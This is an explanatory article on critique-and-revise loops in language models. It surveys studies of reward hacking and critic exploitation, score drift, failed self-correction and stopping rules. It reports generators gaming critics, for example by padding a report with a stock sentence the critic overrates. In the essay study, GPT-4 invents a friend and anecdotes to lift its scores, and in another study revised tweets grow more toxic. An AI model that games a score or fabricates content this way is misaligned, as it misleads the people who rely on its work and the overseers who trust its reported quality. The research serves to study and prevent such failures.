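# Critique-and-revise loops in language models, and how they come to exploit their critics

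## What a critique loop is and what it means to exploit the critic

In a critique loop, one language model produces a piece of work, another comments on it and usually scores it, and the first revises the work in response. The cycle then repeats. Developers use these loops to improve essays, code, and the instructions they give to models, and to train models. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, while a model can read a draft in seconds. But the reviewing model makes mistakes, and a loop that keeps whatever scores well will tend to keep work that benefits from those mistakes.

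A manager asks an office assistant built on a language model for a report on why deliveries ran late last quarter. The assistant writes a draft. A second model checks the draft against a list of criteria, comments that the section on the warehouse gives no figures, and gives it 6 points out of 10. The assistant revises the draft, and the second model reviews it again. After five rounds, the manager receives the version with the highest score and probably never looks at the others.

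The generator is the model that writes and revises. The critic is the model that comments, and it is called a judge when the loop uses only its score or verdict. The rubric is the list of criteria. One model can fill both roles under different instructions. *Self-Refine* (2023), an early example, uses a single model with separate prompts for the first draft, feedback and revision. It involves no training and stops once a preset condition is met.

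### Quality, score and gap

The manager wants a report that explains the delays correctly and helps prevent future ones. A draft's true quality, Q, is how well it does this. Researchers can't measure Q directly, so they estimate it with human readers, tests, or another measure outside the loop, and these estimates have errors too. The loop has only the critic's score, S, as a stand-in, or proxy, for Q.

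The gap is S minus Q, with both on the same scale. A gap in the first round may mean only that the critic grades generously, so the quantity to watch is the gap's growth after that round. Wahi (2026) defines the gap this way in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and adds that it cannot replace reporting the two scores separately. The sign is a convention, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) subtract in the other direction in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

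Reward hacking means raising S without raising Q. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get a higher numerical reward.

Suppose the delivery report starts at Q = S = 6, and the generator produces two possible revisions. One repairs a faulty inference about the warehouse and adds 1 to both numbers. The other inserts a stock sentence that this critic always gives extra marks, "These findings should be read in their broader operational context." This adds 2 to S but takes 0.5 from Q, because the sentence contains no useful information for the manager and makes a clear conclusion less clear.

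| Version of the report | Q | S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Reasoning repaired | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Stock sentence added | 5.5 | 8 | 2.5 |

A loop that keeps the higher-scoring revision picks the sentence and ends at S = 8, Q = 5.5, and the log records a two-point improvement. This requires no malfunction and no intent to deceive from either model, because the loop only has to compare 8 with 7.

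If the loop runs once more and also makes the repair, S reaches 9 and Q reaches 6.5. The manager gets a report that is better than the first draft but worse than the repair alone would have produced. The gap between S and Q can therefore grow even when the work improves overall, and a higher Q does not show that the loop never exploited the critic.

The stock sentence is an example of critic exploitation, a form of reward hacking in which the work changes so as to trigger a fixed critic's errors. A fresh copy of the same critic that had not seen the earlier drafts would also give the report an 8.

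### Goodhart's law and the overoptimization curve

The general idea is much older than language models. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it "for control purposes." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, quotes the remark as the origin of Goodhart's law, which is better known in the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The stock sentence is an example. When people write reports without a critic in mind, the ones that mention context may be the more careful ones, so the sentence would be a fair sign of quality, but it stops being one when a loop adds it to raise the critic's score.

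Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal definition. They compare policies, meaning rules by which a system acts. A score S is hackable with respect to Q if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

S(π) < S(π′) while Q(π) > Q(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the quality. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the score omits the kitchen. An incomplete score can therefore be safe, but rarely is. They prove that once every randomized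 policy is allowed, S is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as Q does, or if S or Q is constant.

By that standard, practically every useful critic is hackable, and the definition doesn't settle whether a particular loop will ever find the bad pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a narrower test of whether optimization has pushed true quality below the starting policy's. The report with only the stock sentence fails this test because its true quality is 5.5, below the starting 6. The report with both the sentence and the repair passes at 6.5, so the test doesn't detect the wasted sentence.

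*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the damage develops as optimization continues. The paper studied reward models, which take an answer and output a single number predicting how much people would like it. Because human labels are expensive, a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. The gold model labeled pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The paper then optimized answers against the small models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

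With both methods the small model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the distance the answers have moved from the original model's (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores.

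Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as much data therefore adds only a fixed amount of room for useful optimization.

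These curves were measured with reward models, so they are only a precedent for critique loops. A reward model returns only a number, whereas a critic also writes comments. A comment such as "the report lacks context" points the generator straight to the stock sentence, but a comment may equally point it to the faulty inference, so comments could move the peak in either direction.

### Which errors do harm

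A critic that makes errors is not necessarily dangerous to optimize against. For example, a critic might grade every report exactly 2 points too high but not favor stock sentences. The first draft gets 8, the repaired draft 9 and the padded draft 7.5. The loop chooses the repaired draft, as it would with a perfect critic, and the gap between score and quality stays at 2. As Wahi shows algebraically, if S = Q + c for a constant c, then S and Q rank all outputs identically. A constant error causes trouble only when the loop compares S with a fixed threshold. A loop set to stop at 8 would stop at the first draft, with the reasoning still broken.

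Random errors are a little worse. If the critic's marks wobble from one reading to the next, some revisions will win by luck. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which S equals Q plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of S then brings, on average, this much extra Q:

Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, and expected quality never falls as the score rises. The gold score did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they conclude that this simple noise cannot be the whole explanation. The shape of the noise also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal itself), the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top scores, and the highest scores go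 mostly to the outputs with the largest errors.

A loop can follow a critic's errors only when the critic consistently overrates some feature that the generator can add. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on loops in commercial use, gives an example from code review. A program had a memory leak, which crashes a service under sustained load. The judge rated its robustness 4 out of 5 and praised its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. Leniency towards tidy naming gives a loop something to pursue, whereas grading everything 2 points too high would not. According to Wahi, using such a judge as a loop's objective turns a single wrong score into a wrong direction, and each round goes further along it. Averaging many readings doesn't fix this, because it removes random noise but leaves systematic bias, as *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves for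 one form of reinforcement learning.

Even when a judge errs consistently, the generator exploits the error only if it produces the pattern that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this condition to predict which flaw a training run will hit first. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that systematic errors a model cannot turn into reward behave much like noise. Some errors may even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove in a simplified setting that undeservedly low marks for mediocre answers can keep training from getting stuck on them.

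### Score drift and side effects

Writers often fail to distinguish critic exploitation from two other things that can go wrong in a loop, one of which is score drift, where the score S rises because the critic has begun to grade differently. In many loops, the critic's input includes its earlier comments and marks alongside each new draft, and that history affects the next mark.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, isolated the effect by having eight models grade the same 20 texts with and without a previous score. The models graded on a scale from 0 to 5, and the previous score, always a low one, came in a note saying that the text was a revision. Seven models gave lower marks with the note, and the marks of the most affected model fell by about 0.7 points on average. The shift was downward because the experimenters chose only previous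 scores below the passing mark. In a loop where scores have been climbing, the earlier scores would presumably raise later marks, though this experiment did not test that.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied a loop that edits essays. A GPT-3.5 judge that could see the dialogue so far rated the revised essays well above the human readers' marks, while the same model stayed close to the humans when shown one essay at a time. Pan and colleagues call this reward hacking because the loop's ratings rose and quality did not. In the terms used here, most of the excess is score drift, because a fresh copy of the judge would not have awarded it. Regrading the final text with a fresh copy of the critic exposes drift but not exploitation, because the fresh copy makes the same mistake about the stock sentence. Detecting exploitation requires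 human readers, tests, or a held-out judge, which is an evaluator that took no part in the loop and whose scores nobody has optimized.

The other thing is a harmful side effect on something the critic never scored. In experiments reported in *LCO* (2026), language models repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, and with unmodified models the tweets grew more toxic in 50 to 80 per cent of runs. The engagement score may have been accurate, but it did not cover toxicity. Whether such a side effect counts as reward hacking depends on how broadly one defines Q. If Q includes everything the account's owner cares about, a popular but vicious tweet is low-quality work, and the side effect is reward hacking. Pan and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving the human graders and the judge the same rubric, so that any disagreement concerns the stated goal. When Q is tied in this way to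 the goal that S is meant to measure, harm to anything else must be measured separately.

### Where a loop stores what it learns

The stock sentence can end up in three different places. In the simplest loop, it appears in one answer and has no effect beyond it. That can still matter a lot when the answer is an important document. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) had models repeatedly revise patent drafts using a judge's feedback, and the judge's scores improved substantially. The judge's rankings matched a professional patent attorney's reasonably well on some dimensions of quality but only weakly on others, so how well a higher score indicated a better patent depended on the dimension.

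A loop can also revise a reusable prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every task. If the loop adds the line "always close by mentioning the broader operational context," every later report will end with such a mention, even if no critic reads it. But anyone who opens the prompt can see the line and delete it. Wahi cautions that this legibility has limits, because a small change in wording may alter a model's behaviour in ways that a reader of the prompt would not foresee.

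Finally, training can store the habit in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The generator then produces the sentence without being instructed to, and the weights contain no line that an engineer could delete. A mistake stored through training is not necessarily more dangerous than one introduced by prompting or by selecting among samples, and Wahi's formal comparison of the three methods gives no general ranking of their danger. Real systems also mix these methods. A team may optimize a prompt, sample several reports under it, keep those that the critic scores highest and use them as training data. If the team later removes the bad line from the prompt, the new model may still write the sentence.

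## How a model revises an answer under written criticism

*Self-Refine*, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, is the usual starting point. It uses one model to write, criticize and revise. If a manager asks for a delivery report, the first call to the model contains the request and returns a draft. The second contains the request, the draft and an instruction to write specific comments that a writer could act on. The third contains the request, all the drafts and comments so far, and an instruction to write a better version. The second and third calls then repeat.

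```
draft = model(first-draft prompt, task)
history = [draft]
repeat up to the round limit:
    feedback = model(feedback prompt, task, draft)
    if feedback contains the stop signal: return draft
    add feedback to history
    draft = model(revision prompt, task, history)
    add draft to history
return draft
```

The feedback call sees only the task and the newest draft, so earlier scores can't influence the grading, as they do in score drift. The revision call sees the whole history, which should keep the model from repeating old mistakes. The stop signal can be a phrase or a high enough score in the feedback. In this basic form, the loop returns its newest draft without checking that it is better than the previous one.

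Madaan and colleagues reported gains from revision of 5 to 40 percentage points over a single draft with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the task. Much of the later research has been about where such gains come from.

### Lessons carried from one attempt to the next

An agent that fails at a long task often has to start again, with no draft to edit. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built a loop for this case in *Reflexion*. An actor model attempts the task and an evaluator marks the attempt, often only as a pass or a fail. A third model reads the attempt and the mark and writes a short lesson. The weights stay fixed, but the actor sees this lesson on its next attempt, along with at most two earlier lessons.

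In one trial, an agent in a simulated house had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and failed. The written lesson included the lamp's location and a plan to go there first, and the second attempt succeeded. With such lessons, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

Outside signals enter the loop through the evaluator. In the household tasks, the evaluator was a hand-written rule that flagged an agent for repeating itself or taking more than 30 actions. For factual questions, it compared the answer with the answer key. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests, and the loop ran the program against them. Running code adds real information even when a model wrote the tests, because whether a program crashes doesn't depend on a critic's opinion.

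The model's tests can be wrong, though. The loop raised accuracy from 80 to 91 per cent on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but lowered it from 80 to 77 per cent on another set, MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to false passes: 16 per cent of the programs that passed the model's tests on MBPP were faulty, against 1 per cent on HumanEval. But a false pass on the first program leaves that program unchanged, so it can't lower accuracy. Some of the drop presumably comes from correct programs that fail a bad test and are then edited by the loop.

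Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop with parts removed, using GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. A single attempt solved 60 per cent of them, and the full loop solved 68 per cent. Without the written lessons, the loop solved 60 per cent. Without the tests, it solved 52 per cent, because the agent could not tell when its program was right and kept editing. An eight-point difference is only four problems, so the experiment alone is weak evidence, but later work found the same harm from forced editing.

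### What the critique contributes

A critique may improve an answer by giving the model information it lacked, such as a failed test, or by clarifying criteria that the first prompt left vague. The answer may also improve only because the model gets another try, whatever the critique says. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports comparisons that separate these explanations, using models that are now several generations old.

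Some earlier studies let the loop stop as soon as its answer matched the answer key. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The CommonSenseQA gain could have come almost entirely without critique. Each question has five options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the options not yet ruled out would raise accuracy to about 88 per cent in the same two rounds.

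Huang and colleagues then removed the answer key and let the models decide whether to keep their answers. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7 per cent on the maths test and 41.8 per cent on the multiple-choice test. GPT-4's maths score fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two, which meant 13 fewer correct answers in a sample of 200.

Huang and colleagues tested whether feedback helps by reminding the model of the criteria, using a *Self-Refine* task that requires the model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt didn't make clear that every word had to appear, but the feedback prompt asked for a list of missing words. With GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the words, first drafts used 81.8 per cent of them, and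 revision lowered this to 75.1 per cent.

In one comparison on maths problems, extra independent attempts helped more than criticism. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers over two rounds reached 83.0 per cent accuracy. A majority vote over nine independent answers, which used the same number of responses, reached 88.2 per cent.

The losses came from answers that were already right. GPT-3.5 kept its maths answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it more often spoiled a right answer than corrected a wrong one. In one example, it correctly calculated what a man who eats two yogurts a day spends on them in 30 days. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and changed the result. More neutral wording did not prevent the losses. Under three different feedback prompts, Llama 2's maths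 accuracy fell from 62.0 per cent to between 30.5 and 41.5. GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 91.5 to 90 or 91 under the same three prompts, but that is a difference of one to three questions and means little. None of the prompts improved either model's accuracy.

### Results with newer models

Current models reason at length before they answer, and may catch errors at that stage that earlier models caught when revising. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed at the first and fifth turns.

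| Model | First turn | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, told which items it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |

In a further test, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the whole checklist but not which items it had failed, and reached 75.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model can make the repairs but can't identify what needs repairing. That seems right but incomplete. Models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the solution, and some of the gain probably came from new information rather than a reminder.

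A critic can also write its own criteria for each answer. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained such a critic in *CriticGen*, and report that revision improved 73 per cent of answers and made 7 per cent worse. GPT-5 judged the answers and had also produced the training data, so the result is better evidence about S than about Q.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence for unaided revision in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They gave five models one chance to revise their answers without outside feedback, and counted wrong answers made right separately from right answers made wrong. The tasks included SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula; the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles; and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). All figures are percentages of the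 questions.

| Task and model | Right at first | Right after revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

SAT is hard to solve but easy to check, since the model only has to put the values into the formula. The second pass on SAT therefore amounts to a test, and no model spoiled more than 2.1 per cent of its answers. On the other two tasks, revision spoiled up to 13.3 per cent of answers. The models in the table repaired about as many answers as they spoiled, but some others repaired many more than they spoiled. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for example, repaired 15.5 per cent of its HLE answers and spoiled 8.5 per cent.

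So the flat claim in Huang and colleagues' title no longer holds, at least for answers that a model can check. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from criticism, because Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting over fresh attempts. *Contextual Drag* (2026) made that comparison for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. The model's accuracy fell over successive revisions, while a majority vote over independent solutions kept improving. The proposed explanation is that old drafts stay in the model's input, and their errors make similar errors more likely in new drafts. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most prone to this, so other models may do better.

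### Why a critic asked for faults finds some

A request to list the problems in a draft presupposes that it has some, so a critic that answers "none" seems not to have followed the prompt. Almost any text can also be criticized for something. The delivery report, for example, could always have more figures or a fuller introduction.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models had to judge whether the code met the requirement. The researchers requested only a yes or no in the first prompt, added an explanation in the second, and in the third also requested a corrected program if the answer was no. The models often rejected correct code, and the more detailed prompts made this worse. In the third prompt, the verdict comes before the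 explanation, so a long written search for faults can't have caused it. I suspect the prompt itself did, since it describes at length what to do with bad code and gives no further task for good code.

The generator tends to act on whatever feedback it receives. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 per cent of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at the same game, so this is the behaviour of one model on one task, but a revision rate near 100 per cent is an easy warning sign to spot.

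Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a simple formula for what happens when every draft has to go through another round. Let Q_t be the share of drafts that are correct after t rounds, α the chance that a revision repairs a wrong draft, and β the chance that it spoils a correct one. Then

Q_{t+1} = Q_t(1 − β) + (1 − Q_t)α.

If α and β stay constant, Q_t approaches α/(α + β) wherever it starts. If a revision repairs 30 per cent of wrong drafts (α = 0.3) and spoils 10 per cent of correct ones (β = 0.1), accuracy approaches 75 per cent. A generator that starts at 50 per cent rises to 60, then 66, and keeps gaining. One that starts at 90 falls to 84, then about 80, and keeps losing. Each revision is still three times as likely to repair a wrong draft as to spoil a correct one, but better first drafts leave fewer wrong answers to repair and more correct ones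 for needless criticism to spoil.

The same arithmetic applies to Stav and colleagues' figures, assuming later rounds would go like the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 starts at 35 per cent on BBEH and has a limit of about 34, so further rounds would gain nothing. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the limit is about 88 per cent, four points above its first answers. On SAT, where Haiku changed no correct answers to wrong ones, the formula gives no limit below 100 per cent.

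### When to stop

A loop can avoid much of this damage by leaving good drafts alone. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) shows this with small code-writing models. When every program had to be revised, each round broke more programs than it fixed; in one set-up the net losses were 6, 7 and then 22 programs. When the loop stopped early and left working programs untouched, the total number solved went up with each round, even though the reviser was no better at revising.

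Most loops run a fixed number of rounds. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that revision improved the work of three models, but by less each time, while each round added about the same cost. A stopping rule with a single threshold, the same in every round, consistently did better than running a fixed number of rounds.

Without tests, the critic usually decides when to stop. *Cycle-of-Thought* (2026), a method for answering questions about tables in document images, stops when the critic reports that no further changes are needed, with a confidence of at least 4 out of 5, or after three rounds. This rule is meant to keep the model from revising correct answers into wrong ones, but it works only if the critic's confidence tracks accuracy. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), a model drew a box around an object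 in a picture and then judged its own box. On average, it gave its boxes about a 40 per cent chance of being right, although most of them were, and its confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy (about 0.23). A loop that waited for high confidence would have gone on revising many good boxes. Models can also stop too early. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the models chose when to finish, typically after three or four turns, and fewer than a third of their answers passed.

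Wu and colleagues derive their stopping rule from the formula. The loop collects several independent votes from the critic, converts them into a probability that the current draft is correct, and revises only while that probability is below α/(α + β). On a maths test set up to stress the loop, this beat five forced rounds by 60.6 percentage points, with an average of 0.72 revisions per problem. The margin is so large because forced revision can spoil correct drafts, nearly 94 per cent of them in the worst runs measured. Estimating α and β requires some labelled data, up to 300 pairs of drafts from before and after a revision. If the critic can barely distinguish correct drafts from incorrect ones, the estimates fail too, and the loop then keeps the current draft unless a new one beats it by a clear margin of votes.

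## When repeated revision raises the score but not the quality

Researchers can count how many wrong maths answers revision corrects and how many right ones it spoils. An essay has no answer key, so the person running the loop usually has only the critic's score to tell whether the last round helped. Pan and colleagues hired 23 human graders to check such scores in their study of essay editing.

### Five rounds on a college application essay

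The study used 23 personal essays for college applications, all from 2019 or earlier, so language models are unlikely to have helped write them. The same model acted as both author and judge, with separate instructions for each role. Half of the experiments used GPT-3.5 and the other half used GPT-4. The judge commented on each draft and scored it from 1 to 10, overall and on four items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The author then rewrote the essay, and the new version replaced the old one even if it scored lower. Each essay went through five revisions.

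Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three previous rounds, which gave four settings. All 23 essays went through every setting, producing 92 chains of drafts per model. The human graders, who had studied or taught the humanities, used the same rubric as the judge. Three of them graded each draft without seeing its history, and nobody graded two drafts from the same chain. A separate copy of the judge, which had no influence on the loop, also graded the drafts one at a time.

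With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marts then climbed and levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for conventions. For depth, details and style, the human marks either stopped improving after the first revision or fell in the last few rounds. GPT-4's marks were also inflated, but less so, and the human marks rose again towards the end. This may mean stronger models are less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

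The gap also depended on who saw what. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

One of the study's sample chains gives an idea of what the revisions were like. A student sets up a choral speaking team, almost nobody comes to practice, and the student learns to inspire people instead of ordering them about. The original ends on a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" GPT-3.5 revised the essay, with both roles seeing three previous rounds, and gave these marks (the sample has a fifth item, originality):

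| Draft | Main change | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | Reworded throughout | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | More rewording, and a moral after the joke | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | None | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | Joke removed, moral extended | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | Moral extended again | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

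Draft 3 repeats draft 2 word for word, although the prompt told the author to edit the essay and not just copy it. Its mark for details still fell by two points, so differences of that size can be noise. The judge asked how the student had built trust in the team, and later what had happened at the team's lunches, which only the student could know. GPT-3.5 wrote general reflection instead, and the last draft ends with the student becoming "a more empathetic, understanding, and effective leader."

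GPT-4 responded differently to the same kind of request. Its sample essay offers general advice about happiness, and the judge's feedback called for personal anecdotes. The second rewrite added a lonely semester at college and a quotation from Seneca, and the third added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. Neither the semester nor Lisa is in the original. The scores rose from 6 on four items and 8 on conventions to 10 on all five.

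An applicant who sent in that essay would be lying to the college, and the rubric's top band for style requires honest writing. But a grader who sees only the finished essay can't tell that Lisa doesn't exist. So although the human marks are a better estimate of Q than the judge's, they still wouldn't account for the lie.

### A shared blind spot or a drifting judge

Pan and colleagues suggest that the same model, acting as both author and judge, misinterprets the rubric in the same way in both roles, and that revision moves the essay towards text the model overrates. This would be critic exploitation. But the separate copy of the judge should also have overrated such text, and its marks stayed close to the humans', so most of the excess in GPT-3.5's marks is score drift. The loop also kept every rewrite, whatever its mark, so the judge's preferences could affect the essay only through the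 comments and marks that the author read.

Some exploitation may remain, since two sets of marks can have similar averages and still disagree about individual essays. Simple drift, where earlier high marks pull up later ones, doesn't explain everything either. In one of the unequal settings, the judge saw three previous rounds and the author saw one. A judge that anchors on its own past marks should have inflated its marks there too, but Pan and colleagues found no significant gap. Perhaps, when both roles see the same exchange, the judge gives the author credit for following comments the judge can still see. Or the difference may be partly chance, since each setting had only 23 essays and a real gap can easily miss statistical significance in a sample that small.

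Forced revision, which also spoils correct maths answers, is one ordinary explanation for the falling human marks. Inflated marks don't explain the fall, because they don't make an essay worse. Under the prompts, the judge had to suggest improvements even if the essay was already good, and the author had to make real edits.

### When the judge has no history to drift on

A second study, *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), removes most of the opportunity for drift. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had six models revise their own work for up to ten rounds, and at each step the model saw only the latest draft or feedback. Unlike the essay loop, this one kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous draft.

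The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. The model listed the errors in its own translation and lost 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. For Q, Xu and colleagues mostly used BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one, and converted its results to the same scale. Their measure of self-bias is the average gap,

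Bias = (1/n) Σ (Sᵢ − Qᵢ).

An average can hide a lopsided pattern, such as many small underestimates and a few huge overestimates. They therefore added a measure of asymmetry. With xᵢ = Sᵢ − Qᵢ and sums over all pairs of translations, it is

dSkew = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|.

This is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if every translation is misjudged by the same amount in the same direction.

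Over ten rounds, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations rising scores while BLEURT scores stayed flat. A graduate student checked 50 Yoruba translations per model from the start and the end, and also found no measurable improvement. The average gap between the model's score and the student's grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini. GPT-3.5's gap started at 19.6, with little room to grow, and reached 21.9. The check was small, with only one rater, but its results agree with BLEURT.

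One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's first translation had "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both the human rater and GPT-4 scored it −11. After two revisions, a few words had changed, but the translation still had four rats developing diabetes. The human rater again gave it −11, while GPT-4 found no errors and gave it a perfect 0.

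The filter makes such a mistake permanent. The highest possible score is 0, so no later draft can beat a translation that the judge has once scored as perfect. Suppose a judge has a one in ten chance of overlooking every error in a bad translation. If all the drafts stay bad, about 65 per cent of the translations (1 − 0.9¹⁰) will have a false perfect score after ten rounds. The average gap between score and quality then grows in every round, although no draft gets worse. It grows because the filter keeps the judge's chance errors. This differs from score drift and exploitation, since the judge's context hasn't filled up and the judge would usually find the errors on a second reading.

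Luck is probably not the only cause. Xu and colleagues also asked the models to reword another system's translations in their own style, and the models then overrated the results, although the rewording had lowered the quality. This suggests that the models consistently prefer their own text. The effect of selection is more directly visible in a test where the models produced several translations at once and picked the one they scored highest. With LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, the gap was 8.8 points for a single translation and 20.9 for the best of 32. Either luck or preference would produce this pattern.

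In another task, the gap between the model's estimated and actual success widened even though the work improved. GPT-3.5 had to write text that included about 30 given words. It included all of them about 2 per cent of the time at first and about 20 per cent by the fifth round, but its estimate of its own success rose much faster, and the real gains then stopped. Revision also made the translations more fluent and easier to understand, at least by an automatic measure. A reader who didn't know Yoruba, and so couldn't check the translations for accuracy, might well have preferred the later versions.

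Better feedback brought real gains. Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own comments with those of InstructScore, a program that had access to the human translation and reported each error's location, type and severity. All three models tested this way improved steadily on BLEURT. After two rounds, GPT-4's translation read "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic", and its human score rose from −11 to −1. InstructScore never gave the correct wording, but it could use the human translation to identify which words were wrong, and most loops have no critic with that access.

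The pattern has also appeared when the loop trains the model's weights. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the share of answers to school maths problems that the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed near 20 per cent.

Harmful side effects, such as the toxic tweets in *LCO*, are a separate problem. Pan and colleagues describe an earlier example when comparing their own work with *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), where engagement and toxicity rose together in tests with simulated readers. More generally, *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that repeated reflection on earlier attempts, without any training, can lead models to game their task.

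### Research papers revised for AI reviewers

Scientific papers are a harder test because their quality depends partly on their experiments and ideas and partly on their prose. Peer review is also already a critique loop, since authors revise in response to reviews. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with models as reviewers. The submissions were 100 human papers sent to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and 100 papers that models wrote on the same topics. An average score of 6 out of 10 meant acceptance, and the loop revised and resubmitted rejected papers for up to six rounds in all.

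The first revision raised the average score from 5.66 to 6.02 for the rejected human papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for the model-written ones. By the third round, the reviewers had accepted every model-written paper.

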